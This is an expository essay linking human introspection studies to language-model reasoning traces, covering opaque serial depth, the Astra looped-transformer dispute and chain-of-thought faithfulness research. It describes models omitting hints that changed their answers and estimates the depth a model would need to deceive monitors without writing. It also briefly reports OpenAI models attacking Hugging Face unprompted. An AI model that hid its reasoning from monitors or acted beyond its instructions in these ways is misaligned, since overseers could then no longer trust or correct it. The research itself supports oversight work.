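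The shoppers therefore failed to mention a cause, and then denied it. They may or may not have invented the reasons they gave. Suppose a shopper said that the last pair felt softer. It was not softer, but it may have felt softer to her because she handled it last, and she may have chosen it for that reason. Her account would then be accurate but incomplete, since position would have influenced her choice by making the pair feel softer. If she thought of softness only when the interviewer asked, she invented the reason. The study cannot distinguish these cases, because it varied only position.

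Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies has a similar difficulty. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, expecting this pair to make them think of "Tide". On average, the study's eight such cues raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They gave explanations such as "My mother uses Tide" and "I like the Tide box".

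Many of these explanations may be correct, even though they sound invented. If 10 per cent of students give the expected word without a cue and 20 per cent give it with one, about half of those who gave it after a cue would probably have given it anyway. A student in that half may be right to cite his mother's detergent. The study shows that the cues influenced some students, but it does not identify them.

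When the researchers asked directly about the cues, about a third of the students said the cues had probably had an effect. But these reports did not match the cues' real influence. For some words, no students reported an effect, and for others, the number who reported one was more than twice the number the cue had probably influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own choices do not observe what caused them, but judge which causes would be plausible, much as an outsider would. This resembles Carruthers's theory that people interpret themselves. A study of a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* supports their conclusion better than the stockings experiment does. In the passage, a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some of the 152 students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference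 to how moving they found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said that it made the passage more moving. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have this effect, and their predictions closely matched the other students' reports. If the readers had been observing their own reactions, their reports should have been more accurate than the predictions of students who had not read the description.

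Under this theory, people will still correctly name the real cause of a choice if it is obvious and plausible, though Nisbett and Wilson would say that they only guessed well. The woman's account of how she reached "Tuesday" is therefore likely to be right if she used the usual method, and likely to be wrong if something odd led her there.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Participants may also have been right that something mattered more than the factor the researchers varied. The researchers had deliberately looked for situations where people would be wrong, so their results do not measure how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They were surprised, however, that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also allowed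 that people might report more accurately if someone interrupted them in the middle of a process or coached them to pay attention to it.

Other psychologists soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also criticised the statistics in several related studies. When they reanalysed one, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, they found clear evidence that people did have access to what had influenced them. They recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it.

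*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. The criticism has some force, because a shopper can notice that a pair feels soft or that she is inclined to choose it, but not that people in general prefer whatever is on the right. The researchers themselves discovered that only by counting choices. The study therefore shows that she had no grounds to deny that the stockings' position had affected her, but not that she was wrong about what she felt or thought.

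### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they had not made. *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) describes the procedure. The experimenter shows a participant photographs of two women's faces and asks which is more attractive. On some trials, a card with the other face is hidden behind each photograph. After the participant points to one face, the experimenter uses a conjuring trick to hand him the other and asks why he chose it.

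*This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) describes an experiment in which researchers switched the faces on three of each participant's 15 trials. Participants missed 308 of the 354 switches, or 87 per cent, an effect the researchers named choice blindness. When participants missed a switch, they were still willing to explain why they had preferred the face in their hand.

This is better evidence that people invent reasons than the stocking experiment, because we can check some of the reasons against the pictures. If a man says he chose a woman for her earrings, and the woman he actually chose wore none, the earrings cannot have been his reason. But if he says he liked her smile, and both women were smiling, he may be correctly reporting why he chose the other woman. Missing the switch does not prove that he invented every reason he gives.

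Participants may also have noticed some switches and been too polite or embarrassed to mention them. A later experiment, which used abstract patterns as well as faces, makes this less likely as a general explanation. In a memory test afterwards, participants often remembered the switched picture as the one they had chosen, so they seem to have believed the reasons they gave.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2013, but used a detailed interview to guide some participants back through how they had chosen. These participants noticed most of the switches. This supports Nisbett and Wilson's suggestion that coaching might help, although the interview may have worked by fixing the chosen face in memory rather than by revealing why the participant had liked it.

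Choosing between two strangers' faces also differs from working out a date because neither face is the correct answer. A participant given the face he did not choose can check it only against his memory. If someone handed the woman a card with "Wednesday" on it and asked how she had got that answer, she could do the division again and see that it was wrong. But the division would check only her answer, so if the card correctly said "Tuesday" and credited her with a method she had not used, she might well accept that method as her own.

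### Thinking aloud

Nisbett and Wilson questioned people after they had chosen. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what the investigator asks and when. In their view, people can report what they are attending to, because that information is briefly available to them. Shoppers never attended to the effect of position, so they have to guess when asked about it.

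Ericsson and Simon recommended having people think aloud while they work on a problem, and distinguished three things that a person might do:

- She says aloud words that she is already saying to herself. This should not change her thinking.
- She puts into words something she has in another form, such as a picture. This takes time, but she should still go through the same steps.
- She explains or justifies what she is doing. This can change her thinking, because she has to consider things she would otherwise have ignored.

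If the woman thinks aloud about the leap year, she might say "three hundred and sixty-six … fifty-two weeks … two over … Tuesday". If the experimenter asks her to justify each step, she may stop to check the division, which she would not have done alone. Her report would then describe a more careful method than she normally uses. If a task takes only a few seconds, the account she gives straight afterwards can also be accurate, but the longer she waits, the more she will fill in by inference.

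Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this theory in 2011 by combining the results of 94 studies. Thinking aloud made practically no difference to people's performance, whereas asking them to describe or explain their thinking improved it. This is good evidence for the distinction, but it does not prove that people use the same method when thinking aloud as when working in silence, because two methods can be equally successful.

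Thinking aloud also doesn't bring out steps that a person takes without attending to them. Peirce's remark about easy reasoning suggests that people take many such steps, especially when they are good at a task. If the man who called Aristotle fallible had been thinking aloud, he would probably have said exactly what he said to himself. The recording would be accurate but would not include the premise that all men are fallible. To find out whether he was relying on that premise, the experimenter would still have to ask him about the cook.

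## How much a language model can compute between written words

Researchers can count the steps a language model takes between two written words, because they know every operation the program performs. Nobody can do the same for the man who called Aristotle fallible, who may have taken any number of steps before his "therefore". Researchers can therefore ask a narrower version of Peirce's question about a language model, which is which steps of its reasoning have to pass through text.

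### Why long calculations need text

Most language models use a design called the transformer, in which results move only upwards through the layers. Layer 20 can use results from layer 19 but not from layer 21.

Suppose a model with 30 layers receives the question about the leap year, and by layer 20 its activations represent the number 366. It has ten layers left to divide by seven and turn the remainder into a weekday. If that takes more than ten layers, the model can return the half-finished result to layer 1 only by writing it out, for example as "366 days is 52 weeks and two days". The next forward pass starts at layer 1 with those words in its input and can use all 30 layers for the rest of the problem.

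The program also stores activations from earlier tokens, so layer 21 of every later forward pass can use what layer 20 computed when the model processed the question. An unwritten result can therefore outlast the pass that produced it. But each further step must happen at least one layer higher, so storage does not add to the ten layers the calculation had left. The stored activations depend entirely on the text so far, so the program could recompute them from the same tokens.

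This limit applies only to serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the previous one. A transformer does a huge number of calculations in parallel, and it can do more of them when the text is longer. It could more easily check a thousand dates at once than count through them in order.

### Counting the steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation between points that someone marked as interpretable. In an ordinary transformer those points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of the forward pass that produces one token.

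Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah calculate a network's depth by breaking the network into operations that take at most two numbers, such as adding, multiplying or choosing the larger. Operations that do not depend on each other's results can happen at the same time, so the depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output.

Their small example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

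- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a fixed number and then replaces a negative result with zero. That is two steps, and the four units work at the same time.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies the four results by fixed numbers (one step), adds up the products (two steps, because it can add them in pairs and then add the two sums), and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). That is four steps.
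- The output multiplies the four new results by fixed numbers and adds them up, which is three steps.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 47 operations in all, but no chain of them is longer than nine.

The same method works for real models. Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google with 62 layers, has 52 layers that look back over a limited stretch of recent text and ten that look back over all of it. Each of the 52 has a depth of 185. Each of the ten has a depth of 165 + 2·log₂*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. Looking up the input token and scoring the vocabulary at the end add 52 steps. The total is

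52 × 185 + 10 × (165 + 2·log₂*T*) + 52 = 11,322 + 20·log₂*T*.

At the model's maximum length of about 128,000 tokens, log₂*T* is 17 after rounding up, and the depth is 11,662. The length of the text has very little effect on the depth, because adding up twice as many numbers in pairs takes one extra step. Doubling *T* adds 20 steps in total.

### What the number does not show

The figure of 11,662 is an upper bound. A network's depth is formally defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same results, and finding that circuit is generally intractable. Finding any circuit that works establishes only that the true depth is no greater than that circuit's. When Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah used a program to do the count, it gave 14,856 for the same model because it missed shortcuts they had found by hand.

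The definition also limits the size of the circuit. Without that limit, almost any function would have a small depth, however much work it normally takes to compute, because the circuit could be a huge table listing the output for every possible input.

The result depends on the rules of counting too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lets a single operation be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so that several steps can merge into one. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives a rule of thumb for standard transformers,

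depth ≈ *L* × (4·log₂*d* + log₂*S* + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the number of activations for each token in a layer, and *S* the length of the text, with the logarithms rounded up. For a model with the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B this comes to 62 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,332, less than half the other figure. Someone who wants to compare two models has to count both the same way.

A bound on depth also doesn't measure how much a model reasons. Each of the 11,662 steps is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition, and nobody knows how many of them make up a step that a person would recognise, such as "two days are left over". A model may use very little of its depth on a question whose answer it has memorised. Training can also get more reasoning out of the same depth. Redwood Research mentions work in which developers trained a model to do in one forward pass several steps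 that it used to write out.

The bound can show that some calculations are too long to fit between two tokens. Complexity theorists widely believe that a computer can solve some problems in a reasonable time that no shallow circuit can solve. But the supporting results concern what happens as problems grow without limit, so they seldom apply to a particular model and a particular question. One theorem from 2024 shows that a transformer without written steps must fail at certain tasks that chain together as many steps as it has layers, provided that the prompt is long enough. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that for a model with 28 layers, the prompt would need about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens.

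### Designs that carry more between tokens

Opaque serial depth is more useful for comparing designs, because some of them differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

A recurrent network passes activations from each token to the next, in addition to the text, so its longest chain of unwritten computation can run along the whole text as well as up through the layers. In latent reasoning, the model reasons without writing a trace. COCONUT, a method developed at Meta in 2024, feeds the activations from the top of the network back in at the bottom, in place of the next token. A looped transformer repeats some or all of its layers several times before producing each token.

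The table gives the growth formulas, most from Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah. *L* is the number of layers, *D* the number of activations per token, *T* the length of the text, *N* the number of latent steps and *k* the number of loops. The last column applies each formula to a network with the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the values show only rough proportions between designs and cannot be compared with the figure of 11,662.

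| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | 62 layers, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) | 1,860 |
| Looped transformer, whole network repeated *k* times | *k* × *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) | 7,440 with four loops |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* | about 1.7 million |
| Latent reasoning | *N* × *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) | about 1.9 million with 1,000 steps |

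If the text is twice as long, the first value rises by about three per cent and the third doubles. These quantities don't limit a model that stores activations in permanent memory and reuses them in later conversations, since it could continue the same unwritten calculation for years.

The recurrent formula can overstate the difference in depth between these models and transformers. Programs usually run Mamba, a recurrent design, one token at a time, but a mathematically equivalent calculation does most of the operations in parallel. Depth is a property of the function, however a program computes it, so Redwood Research assigns Mamba models only a moderately higher depth than comparable transformers.

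Latent reasoning would be a much larger change, because a model that took a thousand latent steps would have a thousand times the depth of a single forward pass. By Redwood Research's count, no model with published weights and a written trace has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly. Developers have instead increased serial computation by letting models write more.

### Who decides what is interpretable

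All these figures assume that tokens are interpretable and activations are not. If people could read the activations halfway up Gemma 3 27B, its opaque serial depth would fall by about half. If they could not understand its reasoning trace, the depth would be multiplied by the number of tokens in the trace. Anyone calculating the depth therefore has to decide first what counts as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that the term has no precise technical definition.

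Two ways have been proposed to decide whether a point in the computation is interpretable. Under one, it is interpretable if people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by examining it. For instance, an experimenter adds a hint to some prompts but not to others, and a reader who sees only the trace has to say which prompts contained it. In practice the reader is usually another language model, since people are slow. A harder version of the test searches for questions that the trace should answer but the reader gets wrong.

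The other way is to look at how the model learned to produce what appears at that point. A model first learns to write by predicting text that people wrote, so its words should mean roughly what they mean to people. Later training often rewards it for getting problems right, so the trace also has to be useful to the model, whether or not anyone else can follow it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah think that human text still shapes current traces more than these rewards do, but that much more training of this kind could change that.

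An experimenter can paraphrase the trace to check whether the model relied only on what the words mean to people. If it did, it should do equally well with the paraphrase. A drop in performance suggests that something in the exact wording mattered, although unfamiliar phrasing can also lower performance when the original wording carried no hidden information.

The question test requires a finished model, whereas developers can apply the training test while they are still planning one. Redwood Research wanted a measure that works in advance, so it turned the training test into a stricter rule. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a point counts as an interpretable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

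1. The model began by learning to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
2. Nobody has since added outputs whose meanings did not come from that material.
3. Nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as a different kind of data.

Ordinary written reasoning passes. A method fails the second condition if it gives the model new tokens with no assigned meaning and lets it find its own uses for them, or if it feeds in a blend of several likely words instead of choosing one. The third condition is meant to rule out tricks, such as using a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into words and back, to pass off latent reasoning as English.

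In Peirce's terms, the rule is about symbols, because it depends on whether the model's outputs started out with the usage that people give them. A trace still passes, and the model still has a low depth, even if further training turns the trace into gibberish. Redwood Research accepts this consequence because nobody can know before training how garbled a trace will become. It considered requiring traces to stay legible, but feared that developers would then train them to look like good English, which might make them less honest. A low depth under this rule therefore shows that the calculation between tokens is short, but does not guarantee that anyone can understand the tokens.

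Even legible text may reveal only the results of reasoning. Some models write a whole passage at once and then revise it in steps. If one version contains "The answer is 8" and the next contains "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

### The dispute over Astra

These distinctions became a public issue in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The technology publication The Information reported that Astra used a looped transformer, also known as recurrent depth. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) collected the reactions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators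 had relied on reasoning traces to work out what happened in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring reasoning traces, but that this monitoring was fragile and becoming less effective, for reasons that did not depend on design changes.

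A looped transformer can write out its reasoning like any other model. Some of the alarm came from the mistaken belief that it can't, as when Kahn describes looping as a process that produces no text except the final answer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, explained that repeating layers adds computation before each token, just as adding ordinary layers does. A model that does more computation per token may need to write fewer tokens, but he noted that making a model larger has the same effect. He is right about depth, since 32 layers repeated twice are no deeper than 64 separate ones.

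Pachocki's reply answers the claim that Astra had abandoned written reasoning, but outsiders could not turn his ratio into a number because OpenAI did not say how deep GPT-4 was. Redwood Research thought that the models just before Astra might have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Pachocki also did not say how Astra stores its activations. In one variant of looping, early loops for a new token can use what late loops computed for earlier tokens. Depth would then grow with the length of the text, even if each token had only a few loops, because unwritten results could pass back down through the network.

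Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worried that OpenAI had used only a few loops but might easily be able to increase the number. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay published the day after The Information's report, includes a guess that Astra used three or four loops. The worry is reasonable, since one research model trained with up to 32 loops could run with 64. But more loops may not help. According to an AI-written literature survey commissioned by the essay's author, the largest published looped model uses only two, and some models become unstable with more than a handful.

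Several critics worried more about what other companies would do next than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

Such a standard would need a threshold, and proposals differ widely. Fabien Roger suggested that an AI relies mainly on text if information never goes through more than 100,000 serial operations before being put into words. He estimated that one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so his limit would allow about 250 passes in a row. Geoffrey Irving, who had discussed such arguments with experts on circuits, objected that a limit on serial depth is not very informative unless it is very low. The measurements so far support Irving, because fairly small increases in depth seem to matter.

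### What models can do without a trace

A model's depth limits how much it can reason without writing, and experiments can measure how much it does. The simplest experiment is to stop the model from writing out its working. Kurtulush gave three small models the same questions twice, once with room for a full reasoning trace and once with a limit of 32 tokens (64 for competition mathematics). The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with a trace.

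| Questions | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic in two to eight steps | 13.8 → 73.6 | 23.1 → 91.1 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 4.7 → 63.3 | 16.8 → 84.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| School science, multiple choice | 82.2 → 85.5 | 90.5 → 90.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |

Traces greatly improved accuracy on the mathematics problems but made almost no difference on the science questions, most of which a model can answer by recalling facts. As the mathematics problems required more steps, accuracy fell without a trace but stayed about the same with one. We would expect this if models have to write out long calculations. The science results are less informative because those questions may have been in the models' training data. Traces did not always help. Qwen 7B solved 74 per cent of a set of programming problems without a trace but only 46 per cent with one.

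The largest of the three models did best without writing out its reasoning, and all three are old by 2026 standards. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes a researcher's impression that Astra can solve hard competition mathematics with no visible working. If so, a large model can now do the computation between tokens for problems that small models could not solve without written steps.

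Some researchers measure this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the longest tasks a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. The essay on Astra's design, whose author had worked on such a study, reports that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon. If that rate held, a model with twice as many layers would have a time horizon about six times as long, because 1.3 to the power of 2.6 is about two, and two to the power of 2.6 is about six. "Within a factor of two" would then cover a large difference in what a model can do silently. The essay warns that the experiments behind the figure had several confounding factors, and that repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

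A longer time horizon does not directly make a model able to deceive. The essay cites an estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in one set of tests. Its author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough to plan a reliable deception without writing anything down, but thinks ten or twenty times its depth might be.

All such measurements depend on getting a model to do its best. A model that answers badly without writing out its reasoning may be unable to solve the problem, or may have the ability but not use it when told to answer at once. Researchers can train it on similar problems to find out, but the training may teach it a new ability. This is one reason Redwood Research wants developers to report depth as well as test results.

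OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what improves two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor: reasoning without writing it down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. The ability to reason without writing improved with some design changes and with lower perplexity. Control over written reasoning improved with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models.

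Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of ten. Lowering this number is the main aim of the first stage of training. A developer who builds a better model of the ordinary kind should therefore expect it to reason better without writing its reasoning down, even if the design stays the same.

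This partly supports Pachocki's remark in September that monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to design, though OpenAI, his own company, found that design matters too. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. A limit on depth would slow this trend but not stop it, because a model that predicts text better can do more with the same number of layers.

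### Signs for the next layer

A calculation that never appears as text can still be in signs. Suppose again that a model's activations at layer 20 represent the 366 days of the leap year. If an experimenter changed only what those activations represent, from 366 to 365, the later layers should arrive at "Monday" instead of "Tuesday". The activations would then stand for the length of the year to the layers that use them, and what those layers compute from them would be the interpretant. Peirce eventually allowed interpretants that are not thoughts, and the broader of his two conceptions of a sign does not require a conscious interpreter.

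Calling these activations signs does not make every cause a sign. When one domino knocks over another, the first makes the second fall but does not stand for anything. The activations do stand for something, because they vary with the number of days that the question implies and the later layers use them as a guide to that number. Activations that have no such use are not signs, even if they affect the output, just as the colour of a molehill is not a sign of a mole. Anyone who thinks a sign needs a conscious interpreter will reject this whole description.

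On the broader conception, the wide claim could be true of everything a language model does between two tokens, whether or not we call it thought. A model that took a thousand latent steps would produce a thousand signs, each interpreted by the next, without writing a word. Max Müller's three raised fingers were also a sign without words, but anyone who saw them could count them. An activation, by contrast, has a use only inside one network, and people have never used it to mean anything.

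These signs are still outward facts of the kind Peirce required. A developer can record every number that a model computes to produce "Tuesday", which nobody could do for the woman's brain. But to someone who does not know how the later layers use those numbers, the record is like the coded text in Peirce's example before the reader has guessed which character stands for "e".

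## Whether a written reasoning trace shows what the answer depended on

A reasoning trace is much easier to read than a list of activations, but a correct calculation followed by a correct answer does not prove that the model used the one to get the other, any more than the woman's two lines proved how she had reached her answer. There are four things to find out:

1. Does the trace affect the answer?
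2. Does it suffice for the answer, so that someone who read only the trace could tell what the answer would be?
3. Does it leave out anything that mattered?
4. Do its words mean to the model what they mean to people?

A trace can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single test cannot establish that it is faithful.

### Two routes from the prompt to the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat the first three as questions about the route information takes from the prompt to the answer. It can go through the trace, as when the model writes down how many days are left over and then uses that number. It can also go directly, because the forward passes that produce the answer take both the prompt and the trace as input. They argue that in a faithful trace, all the information in the prompt that bears on the answer goes through the trace.

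They define three properties, using P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The formula gives the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. This is the amount by which seeing the prompt would further reduce that uncertainty.
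- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the trace. Nobody can establish this from finished transcripts, because it requires changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

An example with invented numbers shows how the tests can disagree. Researchers ask a model the leap-year question 200 times, and in 100 of these runs they add a note that a professor thinks the answer is Monday. The model writes the same trace every time: "The year begins on a Monday and lasts 52 weeks and two days." It answers "Tuesday" in all 100 runs without the note, but in the 100 runs with the note it answers "Tuesday" 50 times and "Monday" 50 times.

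Someone who sees only the trace knows that 150 of the 200 answers are "Tuesday", so the remaining uncertainty is

H(A | C) = −0.75 × log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits.

Someone who also sees the prompt has no uncertainty about the answer in half the runs and one bit in the other half, an average of 0.5 bits. The prompt therefore adds about 0.31 bits of information, so the trace fails the completeness test. The researchers then change "two days" to "three days" in every trace and have the model answer again. This time, 150 answers are "Wednesday" and 50 are still "Monday". Most of the answers changed, so the trace passes the necessity test. Researchers who ran only that test would conclude that the model works from its trace, which is false for a quarter of the runs.

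A trace can also be sufficient for predicting the answer without being necessary for the model to reach it. A reader can predict "Tuesday" from the division in the trace even if the model recognised the question and would have answered "Tuesday" whatever it had written.

The three properties are not quite logically independent, although Jia and colleagues say they are. The prompt cannot remove more uncertainty than the trace leaves, so a trace that fully determines the answer is automatically complete. This matters because many traces end by stating the answer. Suppose the professor's note leads the model to write that the two extra days are a Sunday and a Monday, and it then answers "Monday" because of what it wrote. That trace passes all three tests without mentioning the note. The tests show whether information passed through the trace, but not whether a reader could find it there.

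The researchers measure sufficiency by a second model's uncertainty about the answer when it sees only the trace. To measure the other two properties, they either block the model's access to the prompt or the trace while it answers, or calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token. They tested these measures on two models that had answered difficult science questions with hints in the prompt, keeping only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Four other language models judged that the trace acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The measures based on uncertainty and sensitivity also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the blocking measure of necessity ranked the two models in the opposite order. This is a weak check because, with only two models, ranking them at random would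 give the right order half the time.

### Hints that the model does not mention

Planting a hint is the most common way to look for omissions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested ones, but their written reasoning did not mention the suggestion. The design resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study.

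Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Traces that left out such a hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a reader could not take length as a sign of completeness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more often but acknowledged this in under 2 per cent of cases.

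Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each kind of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. Hints influenced 10,276 answers. Traces acknowledged the hint in between 39.7 per cent (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of each model's influenced answers. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The low figures of 2025 were therefore not typical of all reasoning models, but even the best of the 12 failed to mention the hint in about one in ten of the answers it influenced.

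The percentages depend heavily on what the classifier counts as an acknowledgement. Three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, two of the classifiers agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

Young also searched for keywords, and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it when they answer. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short and leave out most of what is in the trace. A keyword can also appear in a trace that mentions the hint but dismisses it.

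Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logical puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. Someone who reads traces only to find out why a model went wrong would therefore think them much more reliable than someone who wants to know why it was right.

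Traces from recent models still leave out influences of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on health questions in which material added to the prompt changed Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that looked independent of that material. Astra's final answers did cite the material more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the opposite of what Young's keywords suggested, and it is a good reason to read the answer as well as the trace.

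In all these experiments, researchers planted the influences they studied. The results show that a trace can omit something that changed the answer, but they don't measure how often this happens without a planted influence, because then nobody knows what the trace should have mentioned.

### Which steps make a difference

A trace may run to hundreds of steps, and a hint experiment gives one verdict on the whole of it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the steps one at a time. They stopped the model at each point in a trace, had it continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as before. A step's importance is the difference it makes to that share:

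importance of a step = share of matching answers after the step − share before it.

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, and the two sentences look equally important. The first made no difference to the share. After the second, the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the share rose from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

The researchers collected 1,800 responses to 180 mathematics problems from each of three small Qwen models. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the share by more than ten percentage points. Such steps were rare, and made up 1.8 per cent of the smallest model's steps in one test set.

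Before it had written anything, the model was often already likely to reach the answer it eventually gave. The smallest model was on course for the correct answer from the first step onwards in 24 per cent of its responses, and in 61 per cent when it could reason at length. Du and colleagues also cite Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often keep writing long after their answer is settled and call such reasoning "performative".

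A hint can settle the answer early in the same way. The smallest model read 100 accounts of everyday conflicts and judged whether the author was in the wrong. When it saw no suggested verdict, 58 per cent of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When it saw a suggestion, only 15 per cent did, and it agreed with the suggested verdict 95 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent without the suggestion. So even a trace that mentions the hint may consist of steps that no longer affect the answer.

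Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the limited precision of the measurements. Models trained for the task did better on responses that ended in a wrong answer. Of the steps that the stronger trained models ranked in the top half per cent on those responses, about 55 to 60 per cent were consequential. On responses that ended in a correct answer, the figure was only 8 to 16 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing.

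Some of their success with wrong answers may have come easily. The models often produced a wrong answer abruptly at the end instead of building up to it, and a reader can spot a final answer without understanding the reasoning. The result for correct answers matters more, because it means a good solution can be clear and still give little indication of which lines led the model to its answer.

The answer may depend on a step that scores zero, so these figures do not show that 98 per cent of a trace is useless. If the model would always have written "52 weeks and two days" at a certain point, writing it does not change the chances of any answer, and the step scores zero. Du and colleagues accept this limitation, and give the example of a logical expression whose parts a strong model would work out correctly every time. Their measure finds the steps that change the chances of an answer, whereas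 Jia and colleagues' necessity test would also count a step that was predictable but indispensable.

### Right answers with invalid working

A trace is valid if its conclusion follows from its steps, and faithful if it reports what the answer depended on. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should assess both instead of judging a model only by its final answers. Validity is easier to test if a program can check each step.

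*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial school problems for this purpose. One problem asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh with 21 manatees, each with 21 organs of one kind and 18 of another. The problems use only remainders after division by 23, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16, and 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14. The program that generates the problems determines which quantities each step should use, so it can check whether a trace uses the right ones and whether its calculations are correct.

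The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, with valid traces. On new problems of the same length, nearly all the answers were right and nearly all the traces were valid. On longer problems, correct answers followed invalid traces more often. This was true of 31.6 per cent of the correct answers to the hardest problems. More than half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities, which a person skimming could easily miss.

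They also trained models on damaged traces. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered "0" would get about 15 per cent.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 58.0 |
| 10 per cent shuffled | 99.9 | 60.1 |
| 30 per cent shuffled | 98.6 | 27.8 |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7 | 17.4 |

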